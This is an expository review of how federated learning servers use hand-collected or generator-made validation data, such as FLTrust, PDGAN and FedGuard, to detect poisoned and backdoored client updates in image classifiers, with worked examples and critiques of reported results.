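# Synthetic Validation Data from Generative Models for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning

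## How a federated server uses trusted data to judge client updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organizations holding them. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the changed copy to a central server, which merges the copies. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind the photos people take on their phones and what they type there, including passwords.

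A federated server merges updates from clients it cannot check. In a poisoning attack, someone who controls some of those clients can ruin the shared model or plant hidden behavior in it. Many defenses give the server its own small dataset, called a root dataset, against which it can judge each update. Such a dataset is often hard to collect, so some researchers use a generative model to produce a synthetic validation set instead. How good the generated data must be depends on how the server uses them.

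### One round of federated averaging

Each participating device or institution is a client. In the standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), the server opens a round by picking a random fraction of the clients and sending them the current global weights $w_t$. Client $k$ starts from those weights, makes a few passes of gradient descent over its own $n_k$ examples, and returns the result, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages what comes back, and a client with more data counts for more:

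$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the sum of the $n_k$ over all clients in the round. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, also write the rule in terms of the change each client made, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

The two forms give the same model because the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one, so "client update" can mean either the new weights or the change in weights.

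McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two separately trained digit recognizers produced a better model than either one when both started from the same initial weights, but a bad model when they started from different random weights. In each round of FedAvg, all participating clients start from the same weights.

Federated learning is designed so that the server cannot see the data behind an update. The server could still try to infer that data from the update itself. Wei and colleagues describe how someone who sees a client's gradients can reconstruct training examples from them, most easily in the early rounds. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) recovered the full set of labels behind one client's single-step update, although the pictures they reconstructed looked like generic members of each class rather than the private drawings. But a server that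 did this routinely would be violating the privacy that clients joined to protect. It also would not stop a determined attacker, because a malicious client does not have to compute its update from data.

Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that hides individual updates from the server, so scoring those updates requires additional mechanisms. *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a design for detecting intrusions on oilfield company networks, splits each update between two servers so that each learns only whether the update passed the test.

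### What a malicious client can send

Plain averaging offers no protection. The new model is a linear combination of the updates, so a single corrupt institution can drag it arbitrarily far, as *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) points out. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for a participant who may send anything at all.)

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a client's training examples or labels and then lets training run as usual, while in model poisoning the attacker alters the update itself. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) observes that poisoned examples need not look plausible, because the victim never sees them. Model poisoning is the more general threat because, as Cao, Fang and colleagues note in *FLTrust* (2020), an attacker can always compute the update that poisoned data would produce and send that.

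Experiments on synthetic validation data use a fairly small set of attacks. The crudest is random noise, where the malicious client sends random numbers in place of a trained update. In sign flipping, the client trains normally and then reverses the sign of every entry in its update, which pushes the model the wrong way. In label flipping, it trains on wrong labels, such as by relabeling every picture of one class as another; *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) notes that this takes no knowledge of the model's architecture or loss function. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) introduced inner product manipulation, in which the client sends a negative multiple of the true gradient so that the server's aggregate points against the direction of improvement. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) shifts every weight by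 an amount within the normal spread of honest updates. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input carries a trigger, such as a small patch of white pixels, and behave normally otherwise.

Baruch and colleagues calculate how far an attacker can shift the median when 24 of 50 workers are malicious. To control the median, the attacker needs only two honest workers whose values lie further out than the false one. Under a normal distribution, this allows a shift of 1.75 standard deviations on every parameter. Backdoors can instead end up too weak, because averaging dilutes them. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) showed that an attacker can overcome this by scaling up the malicious update until it replaces the global model.

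Most experiments report the share of clients that are malicious, but this can be a poor guide to the strength of an attack. In an experiment with ten clients, Perifanis and Pavlidis had the malicious ones relabel drawings of circles as donuts. When three malicious clients happened to hold 64.3% of the circle drawings, the model misclassified 12.6% of test circles as donuts. The rate was 0.6%, the same as with no attack, when five malicious clients held 21.4% of the circle drawings.

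The older defenses compare the updates with one another, without using any data, and discard the outliers or limit their influence. Krum, for instance, keeps the single update that lies closest to its neighbors, and the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight. Both assume an honest majority, but they can fail even when there is one. Xie and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which three honest workers send gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious workers send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which has the opposite sign from the honest average.

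### Honest clients that disagree

Outvoting poisoned updates works best when honest updates resemble each other. In federated learning they often differ, because each client's data reflect one user or institution. Such data are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). For example, one client may have mostly photos of cats and another mostly photos of trucks.

Experimenters usually imitate this by dividing a standard benchmark with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of proportions. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw a list of class shares for each client,

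$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha\, p)$$

where $p$ is the overall class mix and α > 0 sets how far clients stray from it. As α grows without limit, every client has the overall mix. As α approaches zero, each client holds a single random class. They divided CIFAR-10, a collection of small color pictures in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 pictures each. In the most skewed settings FedAvg reached only 30.1% accuracy with no attacker present, and a momentum term on the server raised that to 76.9%.

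Defenses tested at the same α may have been tested under different amounts of skew, because papers parameterize the Dirichlet distribution differently. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) draws from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}_K)$, with α applied to each of the $K$ classes, and describes α = 0.5 as severe skew. With ten equally common classes, the share of a client's data in any one class averages 10% under both this scheme and that of Hsu and colleagues, but at α = 0.5 its standard deviation is about 12 percentage points in *Rethinking LoRA* and about 24 in Hsu and colleagues' scheme.

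These splits are also artificial. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* notes that standard evaluations divide benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits of MNIST among 20 to 100 synthetic clients. The paper is concerned instead with a handful of hospitals, where each one's data depends on the patients it treats.

*GShield* (2025) notes that skew in clients' data makes honest updates vary widely, so a client with unusual data can look much like an attacker to any method that looks for outliers. Data on the server provide a standard for judging each update that does not depend on what the other clients sent.

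### What the server can do with data of its own

A defense of this kind needs a scoring rule, which uses the server's data to score each client update, and an acceptance rule, which uses the scores to decide which updates to accept. The acceptance rule may apply a fixed threshold, compare each score with the round's average, or cluster the scores.

The most direct score is a model's performance on the root dataset. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) tested two versions of this approach. In the first, the server computes the global model with and without each client, then removes the clients whose inclusion raises the error rate most. The second uses the loss instead, which also reflects how confident the model is in its wrong answers. Cao and colleagues, citing that paper's results, say the approach fails in many cases.

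SafeFL, the defense proposed in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also scores each client's model by its loss on server data. One version accepts only clients whose loss falls below the round's median, so it rejects about half the clients even in a round with no attacker. The other version clusters the losses and rejects the outliers.

The server can instead measure how uncertain a client's model is. If the model assigns probability $p_c$ to class $c$, the entropy of its prediction is

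$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

With ten classes, the entropy of a model's prediction ranges from 0, when all the probability is on one class, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when the probability is spread evenly. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a filter by Park and colleagues that computes this entropy on public data and rejects updates above a threshold, because high entropy went with low accuracy in their experiments. An advantage of the filter is that it needs only inputs, not labels. Without labels, however, it can't detect a model that is confidently wrong, since such a model has low entropy. Label flipping can produce a model like this.

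The server can instead train on the root dataset, as a client would, and measure whether the clients' updates point in the same direction as the server's.

### FLTrust step by step

FLTrust, the defense of Cao and colleagues, works this way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FL-OA*, credit it as the first to derive a trusted update from a root dataset on the server. In each round the clients train as usual and send their updates $\Delta_k$. Meanwhile the server trains the current global model on the root dataset with the same procedure and obtains its own update, $\Delta_0$. It then scores each client by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, and sets negative values to zero:

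$$s_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle \Delta_k, \Delta_0\rangle}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right)$$

This is the trust score. Next the server stretches or shrinks every client update to the length of its own,

$$\tilde{\Delta}_k = \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k$$

and moves the global model by the trust-weighted average, with a learning rate $\eta$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_k s_k \tilde{\Delta}_k}{\sum_k s_k}$$

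If every score is zero, the fraction is undefined, and Perifanis and Pavlidis apply the server's own update instead. The formula no longer includes dataset sizes, so a client gains nothing by claiming to have a lot of data.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and the server update is (1, 0), which has length 1. Clients A and B are honest, and C is malicious.

| Client | Update sent | Length | Cosine with (1, 0) | Trust score | Rescaled update |
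|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (1.6, 1.2) | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| B, honest | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| C, malicious | (−6, 8) | 10 | −0.6 | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

A plain average of the three updates is about (−1.37, 2.93), so C alone is enough to move the first weight in the wrong direction. Under FLTrust, C has a trust score of 0. A and B contribute 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.6 × (0.6, −0.8) = (1, 0), and dividing by the total trust of 1.4 gives (0.71, 0). The second weight doesn't change because the honest clients' contributions to it cancel out.

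If C is more careful and sends (6, 8), its cosine is 0.6, the same as B's, and it receives 30% of the total trust. The aggregate becomes (0.68, 0.24). C has pushed the second weight in the direction it wanted, but only a little, because rescaling cut its update from length 10 to length 1. Plain averaging would have given (2.63, 2.93).

The careful attacker is the more realistic case. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran FLTrust on ten clients adapting a sketch recognizer, and every client got a positive score in every round. Honest clients averaged 0.38 to 0.43 and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29. When three of the ten clients were planting a backdoor, FLTrust reduced their combined weight to 18.2%, from 34.3% under FedAvg. The attack success rate, the share of triggered pictures that the model classified as the attacker wanted, fell from 21.9% to 1.8%. When all ten clients were malicious, the defense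 had almost no effect because it could only reweight poisoned updates.

Cao and colleagues also removed the components one at a time, on MNIST digits with a skewed split. The complete method had a test error of 5% to 6% under every attack they tried. Without the cut at zero, the error was 28% with no attack and at least 90% under attack. Without rescaling, an attacker who scaled up a backdoored update raised the error to 94%. Adding the server's own update to the average with full trust also let an attacker who knew the defense raise the error to 94%. Training on the root dataset alone gave an error of 21%, so the dataset was far too small to replace the clients' data, though it was large enough for judging their updates.

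### A root dataset collected by hand

The root dataset in those experiments had 100 examples. Cao and colleagues require it to be clean, meaning free of poisoned examples, and expect the service provider to collect and label it by hand. For example, Google had employees type on its Gboard phone keyboard to build a root dataset for next-word prediction, and a company could hire people to label some digits. Collecting the data costs little for tasks like these. They concede that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the root data.

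Beyond its size and cleanliness, the root dataset is also assumed to resemble the clients' data. In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues drew it at random from the clients' clean training data and then removed those examples from the clients. The server therefore had a representative sample of the data that federated learning is supposed to keep from it. Their security theorem likewise assumes that root and client data are drawn independently from one distribution. Under that assumption, and with a strongly convex loss, the theorem bounds how far the learned model can be from the ideal one, for any number of malicious clients. The remaining error includes a factor that is inversely proportional to the square root of the root dataset's size, so quadrupling the data halves that factor. Cao and colleagues also tested root datasets skewed toward one class and found that the method tolerated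 the skew only up to a point. *XFED* (2026) measured the same weakness on another dataset.

A representative sample is harder to get outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues cite privacy and regulation as the obstacle, and Dou and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume the server has such a sample, because it cannot determine the distribution of data it never receives. Public data are an imperfect substitute. When McMahan and colleagues introduced federated learning, they pointed out that people write chat messages differently from Wikipedia articles, and that the photos on their phones probably look quite different from those on Flickr. This mismatch was part of the reason for developing federated learning.

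Labels are harder to get for specialized tasks. The datasets on which Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust include tissue images from colorectal cancer patients, which a company cannot ask its office staff to label. *PVBRF-ID* suggests capturing clean network traffic on a testbed. This avoids privacy problems, but the traffic comes from the testbed rather than the sites where the detector will run. Client data also change as users add and delete things, so a root dataset will gradually stop resembling them unless someone updates it.

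Some approaches avoid this problem without generating data. Zhang and colleagues have an outside organization that already owns suitable data do the scoring, though they acknowledge that its data will differ from the clients' and skew the reference update. Perifanis and Pavlidis kept 1,000 examples from an earlier stage, when the provider trained the model centrally. Both approaches are sensible where such data exist.

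### What a generator has to supply

A generator that replaces the collected dataset must produce inputs on which honest and malicious models behave differently. It is less clear whether those inputs must also look like client data. Dou and colleagues argue that they need not, as long as the inputs distinguish the two kinds of model.

The other requirements for the trusted data depend partly on the scoring rule. An entropy filter doesn't need labels, but accuracy, loss and FLTrust's reference update all need correct ones. If the generator draws a 7 when the server asked for a 1, the server penalizes clients whose models correctly classify the image as a 7. The data must also cover all the classes. If a class is missing, an accuracy test can't detect attacks on it, and the reference update moves away from those of honest clients who hold that class. Finally, the generator must not depend on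 the attacker, which is hard to ensure. For example, the server in *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) starts its generators from 200 images that it reconstructs from the gradients of the first 20 training rounds. If malicious clients took part in those rounds, they influenced the images.

Four families of generative model could supply the server's validation data. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random noise into examples, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. As training proceeds, the generated examples become harder to distinguish from real ones. *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) uses the conditional form, in which the generator also takes a class label as input. The server can then request ten examples of each class and know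 what label each one should have.

A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an example into a short list of numbers (a latent vector), and a decoder, which rebuilds the example from that vector. Training also pushes the latent vectors toward a simple known distribution, so the trained decoder can turn a random vector from that distribution into a new example. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026) uses a related method with a frozen encoder and decoder. Clients send summary statistics of their latent vectors for each class, and the server uses these statistics to sample new vectors, which it then decodes.

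Flow matching trains a network to predict a velocity at every point between random noise and real data. The generator creates an example by starting with a random noise point and moving it along these velocities in small steps until it lies among the real data. *FedFG* (2026) bases its robust federated learning method on this type of generator.

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise that has been added to real examples. It generates new examples by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. Text-to-image versions take a written description instead of the class label that a conditional GAN takes, so a server can use one that somebody else has already trained. *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels* (2024) used Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, to test how well its method works without a clean set of real validation images.

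## GANs trained by the server

The idea of generating the server's dataset goes back at least to *PDGAN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2019), in which the server trains a GAN to reconstruct training data from the clients' updates. The server then measures the accuracy of every client's model on the reconstructed data. If a client's accuracy falls below a preset threshold, the server treats the client as an attacker and leaves its parameters out of the current round only. An honest client that fails one audit can therefore contribute in later rounds, but an attacker can also try again.

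The journal version, *Detecting and mitigating poisoning attacks in federated learning using generative adversarial networks* (2022), calls the generated examples "auditing data". Both papers test the defense on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and conclude that auditing mitigates the attacks.

A GAN's discriminator needs real examples to learn from. According to *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Zafar, Teixeira and Toor, 2025), PDGAN gets them from an external validation dataset, so it still needs collected data. At best, the generator can turn that dataset into a larger one that looks more like the clients' data.

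*An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (2020) describes mGAN-AI, an earlier attack that uses the same components. It trains a GAN on each client's updates and an auxiliary dataset to reconstruct a chosen victim's training examples, and it works only when clients have mostly similar data. If the server uses such reconstructions for defense, they serve better as a test the closer they are to the clients' real data, but they also reveal more to the server about data it was never supposed to see.

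A preset accuracy threshold also can't work from the first round. An untrained ten-class model is right about 10% of the time, so any threshold high enough to catch attackers would reject everyone. The server can't apply the threshold until honest models are reasonably accurate and the GAN produces usable examples, and it needs another defense in the meantime. It then has to keep training the GAN because the data distribution drifts over the rounds, as the survey *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) notes. The survey also notes that GANs produced worse data in non-IID settings.

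### The global model as discriminator

Zafar and colleagues need no external dataset because they train their generator using only the current global model, which the server already has. SafeFL instead reconstructs its data from the sequence of global models over many rounds. One round of Zafar and colleagues' method goes as follows.

1. The server picks the round's clients and sends them the current global model.
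2. While the clients train, the server makes a copy of that model and freezes it. The copy takes the place of the discriminator.
3. The server draws random noise and a class label, and the generator turns them into an image. The frozen model then assigns the image a probability for each class.
4. The server compares those probabilities with the label it requested and adjusts the generator's weights so that the requested class becomes more probable. It repeats this for many batches.
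5. The trained generator produces $q$ images for each of the $C$ classes, which makes a synthetic validation set of $qC$ labeled images.
6. The server tests every client's model on this set, applies an acceptance rule to the scores and aggregates the models that pass.

The generator minimizes the cross-entropy between the requested label and the frozen model's prediction. If $G(z \mid y)$ is the image that generator $G$ makes from noise $z$ and label $y$, and $D_y(x)$ is the probability that the frozen model $D$ gives to class $y$ for image $x$, the objective is

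$$\min_G\ \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y}\left[-\ln D_y\big(G(z \mid y)\big)\right]$$

The loss is 0 when the frozen model assigns the requested class a probability of 1 for every image, and ln 2, or about 0.69, when it assigns a probability of one half.

Despite its name, this method isn't really a GAN. The discriminator never changes, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator assigns to the requested class, rather than to pass as real. The process uses no real images, so whatever the generator learns about the digit 3 comes from the global model's weights.

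This design has a privacy advantage over PDGAN. Every client that takes part in a round receives the global model and could train the same generator, so the server learns nothing those clients couldn't. The generator might still reveal something about the training data. *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* describes model inversion, an attack that recovers a generalized picture of a class from a trained model, and the generator is trained to produce something similar.

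### Three acceptance rules

The server scores each client's model on the synthetic set, typically by accuracy or loss. Zafar and colleagues offer three rules for accepting models. The fixed rule accepts every model that scores above a constant threshold. The adaptive rule resets the threshold each round to the mean of that round's scores, or in some variants the median. The clustering rule splits the scores into two groups with K-means and keeps the larger group.

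The rules behave very differently when attackers outnumber honest clients in a round. Suppose four honest clients have accuracies of 96, 94, 92 and 90% on the synthetic set, and six malicious ones have 15, 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10%.

| Acceptance rule | Threshold | Accepted models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 50% | 50% | 4 honest |
| Mean | 44.7% | 4 honest |
| Median | 14.5% | 4 honest, 1 malicious |
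| Two clusters, keep the larger | none | 6 malicious |

The scores separate the two groups perfectly, but the clustering rule still makes the worst possible choice because, like the older defenses, it assumes an honest majority in every round. The mean does well here because accuracy can't go below zero, which limits how far bad models can lower the mean. Loss has no upper limit, so if the server scores by loss, one client that sends a terrible model can raise the mean enough for a moderately poisoned model from another client to pass.

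Using the mean score as the threshold has a drawback when there is no attack, since some honest client nearly always falls below it. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but someone has to choose it. Zafar and colleagues say the right value may vary between models and datasets. They also criticize earlier defenses for relying on preset quantities of this kind.

### Do the images need to look real?

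Zafar and colleagues argue that a classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and that poisoning shifts the boundaries between those regions. Inputs that reflect the global model's boundaries can therefore expose a client whose model's boundaries have moved, whatever the inputs look like to a person. The researchers don't claim that the generated images look like client data. In the revised version of the paper, they illustrate the argument with two-dimensional toy data.

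The argument is sound for images near a boundary, because a small shift there changes the predicted class. But the training objective pushes images away from boundaries. On the boundary between two classes, the frozen model gives each a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. At a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. The longer the generator trains, the deeper its images move into the region where the global model is confident, so images near a boundary are a sign of unfinished training.

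Images deep inside a class's region still expose an attack that ruins the whole model, but they are much less useful against one that moves a single boundary slightly. Even if an attacker makes the model misclassify every image of one class as another, its accuracy on a balanced ten-class set drops by only about 10 percentage points. The accuracy of models from honest clients with unusual data can easily differ by that much.

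The objective doesn't require variety either. A generator could ignore the noise and produce the same image of a 3 every time, and if the global model assigns that image to class 3 with probability 1, the loss for that class is zero. The server would then have $q$ copies of one test image per class. Luo, Wang and colleagues also train a conditional generator on the server in their method, DFRD, but they make diversity a separate goal, alongside fidelity and transferability. The cross-entropy loss used by Zafar and colleagues measures only fidelity to the global model.

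Transferability may be less of a problem in this setting than between independently trained networks, where it is easy to find strange images that one network classifies confidently and the other doesn't. All the clients in a round start from the same global weights, so honest models remain fairly similar to the frozen copy and to each other. In the experiments, most honest models passed a fixed threshold, so images don't have to be realistic to separate honest models from badly damaged ones.

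### Results with 10 to 30% malicious clients

The experiments used 100 clients, of which 10, 20 or 30 were malicious. In each round the server picked ten clients at random, and each trained for ten passes over its data. In the paper's first version, the small network LeNet-5 trained for 100 rounds on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the larger ResNet-18 trained for 200 rounds on CIFAR-10.

Zafar and colleagues divided the data with Dirichlet α = 1.0 for the setting they call IID and α = 0.5 for the non-IID one. The "IID" label is loose, since the clients' class proportions are uneven in both settings and differ only modestly between them. Even under the milder of the two Dirichlet conventions, the standard deviation of a class's share of a client's data is about 9 percentage points at α = 1.0, compared with 12 at α = 0.5.

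The three attacks meant to ruin the model were crude. In the random noise attack, malicious clients added large random numbers to their weights, and all sent the same perturbed model. In sign flipping, they multiplied their update by −5. In label flipping, they shifted every label by one, so that a 0 became a 1, and then scaled the resulting update by 4.

This table shows the final test accuracy, in percent, at α = 1.0 with 30% malicious clients. Each cell lists accuracy under random noise, label flipping and sign flipping, in that order. Without an attack, FedAvg reached 99% on MNIST, 89% on Fashion-MNIST and 88% on CIFAR-10.

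| Defense | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (no defense) | 15 / 11 / 10 | 12 / 40 / 10 | 10 / 47 / 10 |
| Median | 10 / 11 / 11 | 10 / 10 / 10 | 12 / 48 / 41 |
| Trimmed mean | 10 / 11 / 11 | 10 / 10 / 10 | 11 / 45 / 31 |
| Geometric median | 10 / 11 / 11 | 10 / 10 / 10 | 11 / 46 / 63 |
| MultiKrum | 10 / 11 / 11 | 10 / 10 / 10 | 10 / 51 / 29 |
| Generated data, fixed threshold | 99 / 99 / 99 | 88 / 88 / 88 | 86 / 86 / 86 |
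| Generated data, two clusters | 99 / 64 / 11 | 88 / 70 / 10 | 86 / 87 / 86 |
| Generated data, median threshold | 60 / 11 / 10 | 50 / 78 / 28 | 14 / 78 / 41 |

The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. MultiKrum is a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one.

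The fixed threshold clearly works best, losing almost no accuracy under any of the three attacks. Most other results on the two simpler datasets are close to 10%, the accuracy of a model that gives the same answer for every picture. Some of these results come from defenses that use generated data, so having the synthetic set isn't enough by itself.

Much of this pattern probably comes from the sampling. When 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, the chance that at least six of the ten are malicious is about 3.9%. Over 100 rounds, a defense that needs an honest majority in every round will face about four such rounds on average, and the chance of at least one is 98%. With a fixed threshold, the server judges each model separately, so it doesn't matter how many others are malicious. Zafar and colleagues give the same explanation for the failures of their median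 threshold.

With 10% malicious clients, the advantage over the best older defenses nearly disappears, so a server that expects few attackers gains little accuracy from training a generator. The plain median kept 99% accuracy on MNIST under all three attacks, 88% on Fashion-MNIST and 86 to 88% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99%, 89% and 88% for the fixed threshold.

The paper's text reports better results for the adaptive thresholds than its tables do. The text gives their accuracy as 99% on MNIST under sign flipping with 30% malicious clients, but the table for α = 1.0 lists 10% for the median threshold, and 53% and 11% for two mixed variants.

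The fixed threshold also had better true positive rates, the shares of malicious updates rejected. With 10% malicious clients at α = 1.0, it rejected all malicious updates on all three datasets under noise, label flipping and sign flipping, but missed nearly all backdoored ones. On MNIST, the clustering rule rejected 100%, 92% and 78% of malicious updates under the first three attacks, respectively, and MultiKrum rejected 64% under each.

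MultiKrum's 64% detection rate was close to the best it could achieve at this setting, because it rejects a preset number of updates per round, here one out of ten. A random sample of ten clients often includes two or more malicious ones, and in about a third of rounds it includes none, so even a perfect ranking of the updates would catch only about 67% of the malicious ones. With 20% malicious clients, MultiKrum's results were less consistent. On MNIST it caught 28% of the noisy updates, 73% of the label-flipped ones and 74% of the sign-flipped ones, while the fixed threshold again caught them all.

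The biggest gap in the evaluation is that none of the five older methods used for comparison has data on the server. Zafar and colleagues discuss FLTrust and PDGAN but don't test either. The results show that a test set made from the global model can beat having no test set when there are many crude attackers, but not how it compares with 100 hand-labeled digits, which would be the natural alternative for a task this easy. The tests also leave out attacks designed to stay within the normal spread of honest updates, such as the one by Baruch and colleagues.

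### What the generator costs

The server trains the generator while it waits for the clients, so a fast enough server needn't delay the round. The revised paper reports that training the generator takes less computation as the rounds go on, and more when clients' data are non-IID. A plausible reason is that a well-trained global model has clearer class regions, which the generator can learn in fewer steps, while uneven client data make the global model less stable from one round to the next.

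Zafar and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation and say it may make the method hard to use in large deployments. The server trains one generator per round however many clients take part, then runs each client's model on $qC$ images, so only the testing grows with the number of clients. But a bigger model or larger images would increase the computation in every step of generator training. The largest images in these experiments were 32 by 32 pixels.

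### Learning a judge from the model under attack

The labels in the synthetic set come from the global model. An image counts as a 7 because the server asked for a 7 and the global model, in its current state, classifies the result as a 7. Once the generator has finished training, the frozen global model classifies nearly every synthetic image "correctly" by construction. A client's accuracy on the set is then roughly the share of images on which the client's model and the old global model agree:

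$$\text{score of client } k \;\approx\; \frac{1}{qC}\sum_{j=1}^{qC} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{client } k\text{'s model and the global model agree on image } j\big]$$

So the score measures how little a client has changed the model's classifications. A client that returns the global model untouched would score close to 100%, while correcting one of the global model's mistakes can only lower an honest client's score.

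This is acceptable when the global model is mostly right, since large disagreements with a good model are usually errors. At the start of training, however, the model is random. The generator can find images that it classifies as a 3, but they are unrelated to real threes, and there is no reason to expect honest clients' models to agree on them after training on real data. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an initial model that is "reasonably reliable and uncontaminated", but their pseudocode starts from random weights and filters updates from the first round.

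They also tested whether the defense works better when the global model has trained longer before the attack. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of clients planting a backdoor, they started the attack after 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 rounds of clean training. With more clean training, the defense detected more malicious updates and the backdoor worked less often. They attribute this to the generator, which learns more accurate information from a better-trained model.

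A poisoned global model is worse than an untrained one because it can bias the filter in the attackers' favor. Suppose a label-flipping attack succeeds in one round, and the global model now classifies a 0 as a 1. When the server uses the generator to produce a 1, the result may well look like a 0. The attackers' next models classify it as a 1 and score well. Honest clients' models, which training has pulled back toward the correct labels, classify it as a 0 and score badly. The filter could then remove the updates that would have repaired the global model.

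The MNIST results fit this account but don't prove it. With 30% malicious clients, the clustering rule ended at 11% accuracy under sign flipping, as if the model had never recovered from a round with a malicious majority. On CIFAR-10 the same rule ended at 86%, even though about eight of its 200 rounds would have had a malicious majority. Such a round evidently doesn't always ruin the model, and the paper doesn't track individual rounds closely enough to explain the difference.

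Zafar and colleagues suggest three ways to get a reliable first model: train it with a small set of trusted clients, start from a pretrained model, or use a robust aggregation method for the first rounds. Trusted clients supply the same thing as a root dataset. Using a pretrained model means trusting whoever trained it. Robust aggregation needs no outside help, but it has to work in every early round. If 30% of clients are malicious and ten clients take part in each round, attackers have about a one in three chance of being the majority in at least one of the first ten rounds.

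## Generators built from client models or a small real sample

A generator trained against the global model takes its labels from the model that attackers are trying to corrupt. Training the generator on real data avoids this. In FedGuard and FedFG, clients train generators on their own data and send them to the server, while in GuardFed the server expands its own small table of real data. The generated data should then be closer to what clients hold, and the server can use it before the global model is accurate. But when clients supply the generators, malicious clients also contribute to the validation data meant to detect them.

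### A decoder from every client

Chelli, Prigent and colleagues (2023), in *FEDGUARD*, have each client train a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), whose encoder and decoder both receive the class label. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and latent vector $z$, training the encoder $q_\theta$ and decoder $p_\phi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\phi(x \mid z, y)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\theta(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,p(z \mid y)\big)$$

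The first term rewards faithful reconstruction, and the second keeps the latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution. Anyone with the decoder can therefore generate new images of any class it has learned.

Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues (2024), in *FedCAM*, describe a round of FedGuard as follows.

1. The server sends the clients the global model and a CVAE.
2. Each client trains both on its own data.
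3. The client returns the trained model and the decoder, but not the encoder.
4. The server samples labeled images from the decoders.
5. The server tests every client's model on these images and leaves the poor performers out of the average.

Chelli and colleagues tested FedGuard with 100 clients under label flipping, sign flipping, additive noise and a "same value" attack, in which a malicious client sets every entry of its update to the same number. They report that it beat earlier defenses and still worked with up to 50% malicious clients, where other strategies failed. FedGuard needs no auxiliary dataset or pretraining, and it protects the model from the first round.

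The 50% figure is surprising for label flipping, because malicious clients supply decoders too. Suppose the server takes equally many images from each decoder, and a fraction $m$ of the clients relabel all their images before training both networks. Their decoders then generate mislabeled images, so an honest model gets about $1-m$ of the test set right and a malicious one about $m$. At $m = 0.3$ the scores are roughly 70% and 30%, which are easy to separate, but at $m = 0.5$ they are equal. The defense can only work at $m = 0.5$ if the malicious decoders do less harm than assumed here, for instance because the attackers did not tamper with them. Under noise or sign flipping the problem needn't arise, since an attacker can ruin its classifier and still send a normally trained decoder.

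Uneven data across clients is a problem even without an attacker, because a client with no pictures of trucks can't train its decoder to generate them. The server therefore has to know which classes to request from each client.

*FedGuard* by Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) presents an unrelated method with the same name. It relies on membership inference (testing whether a model has trained on given examples) and a mini-batch that the server specifies. GuardFed, described below, is a third method.

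### What it costs to send a generator

FedGuard moves generator training to the clients, which may be phones, and also requires them to upload the trained generators. Chelli and colleagues call the overhead "tuneable", while Bellafqira and colleagues think the communication and the demands on clients will make the method hard to scale.

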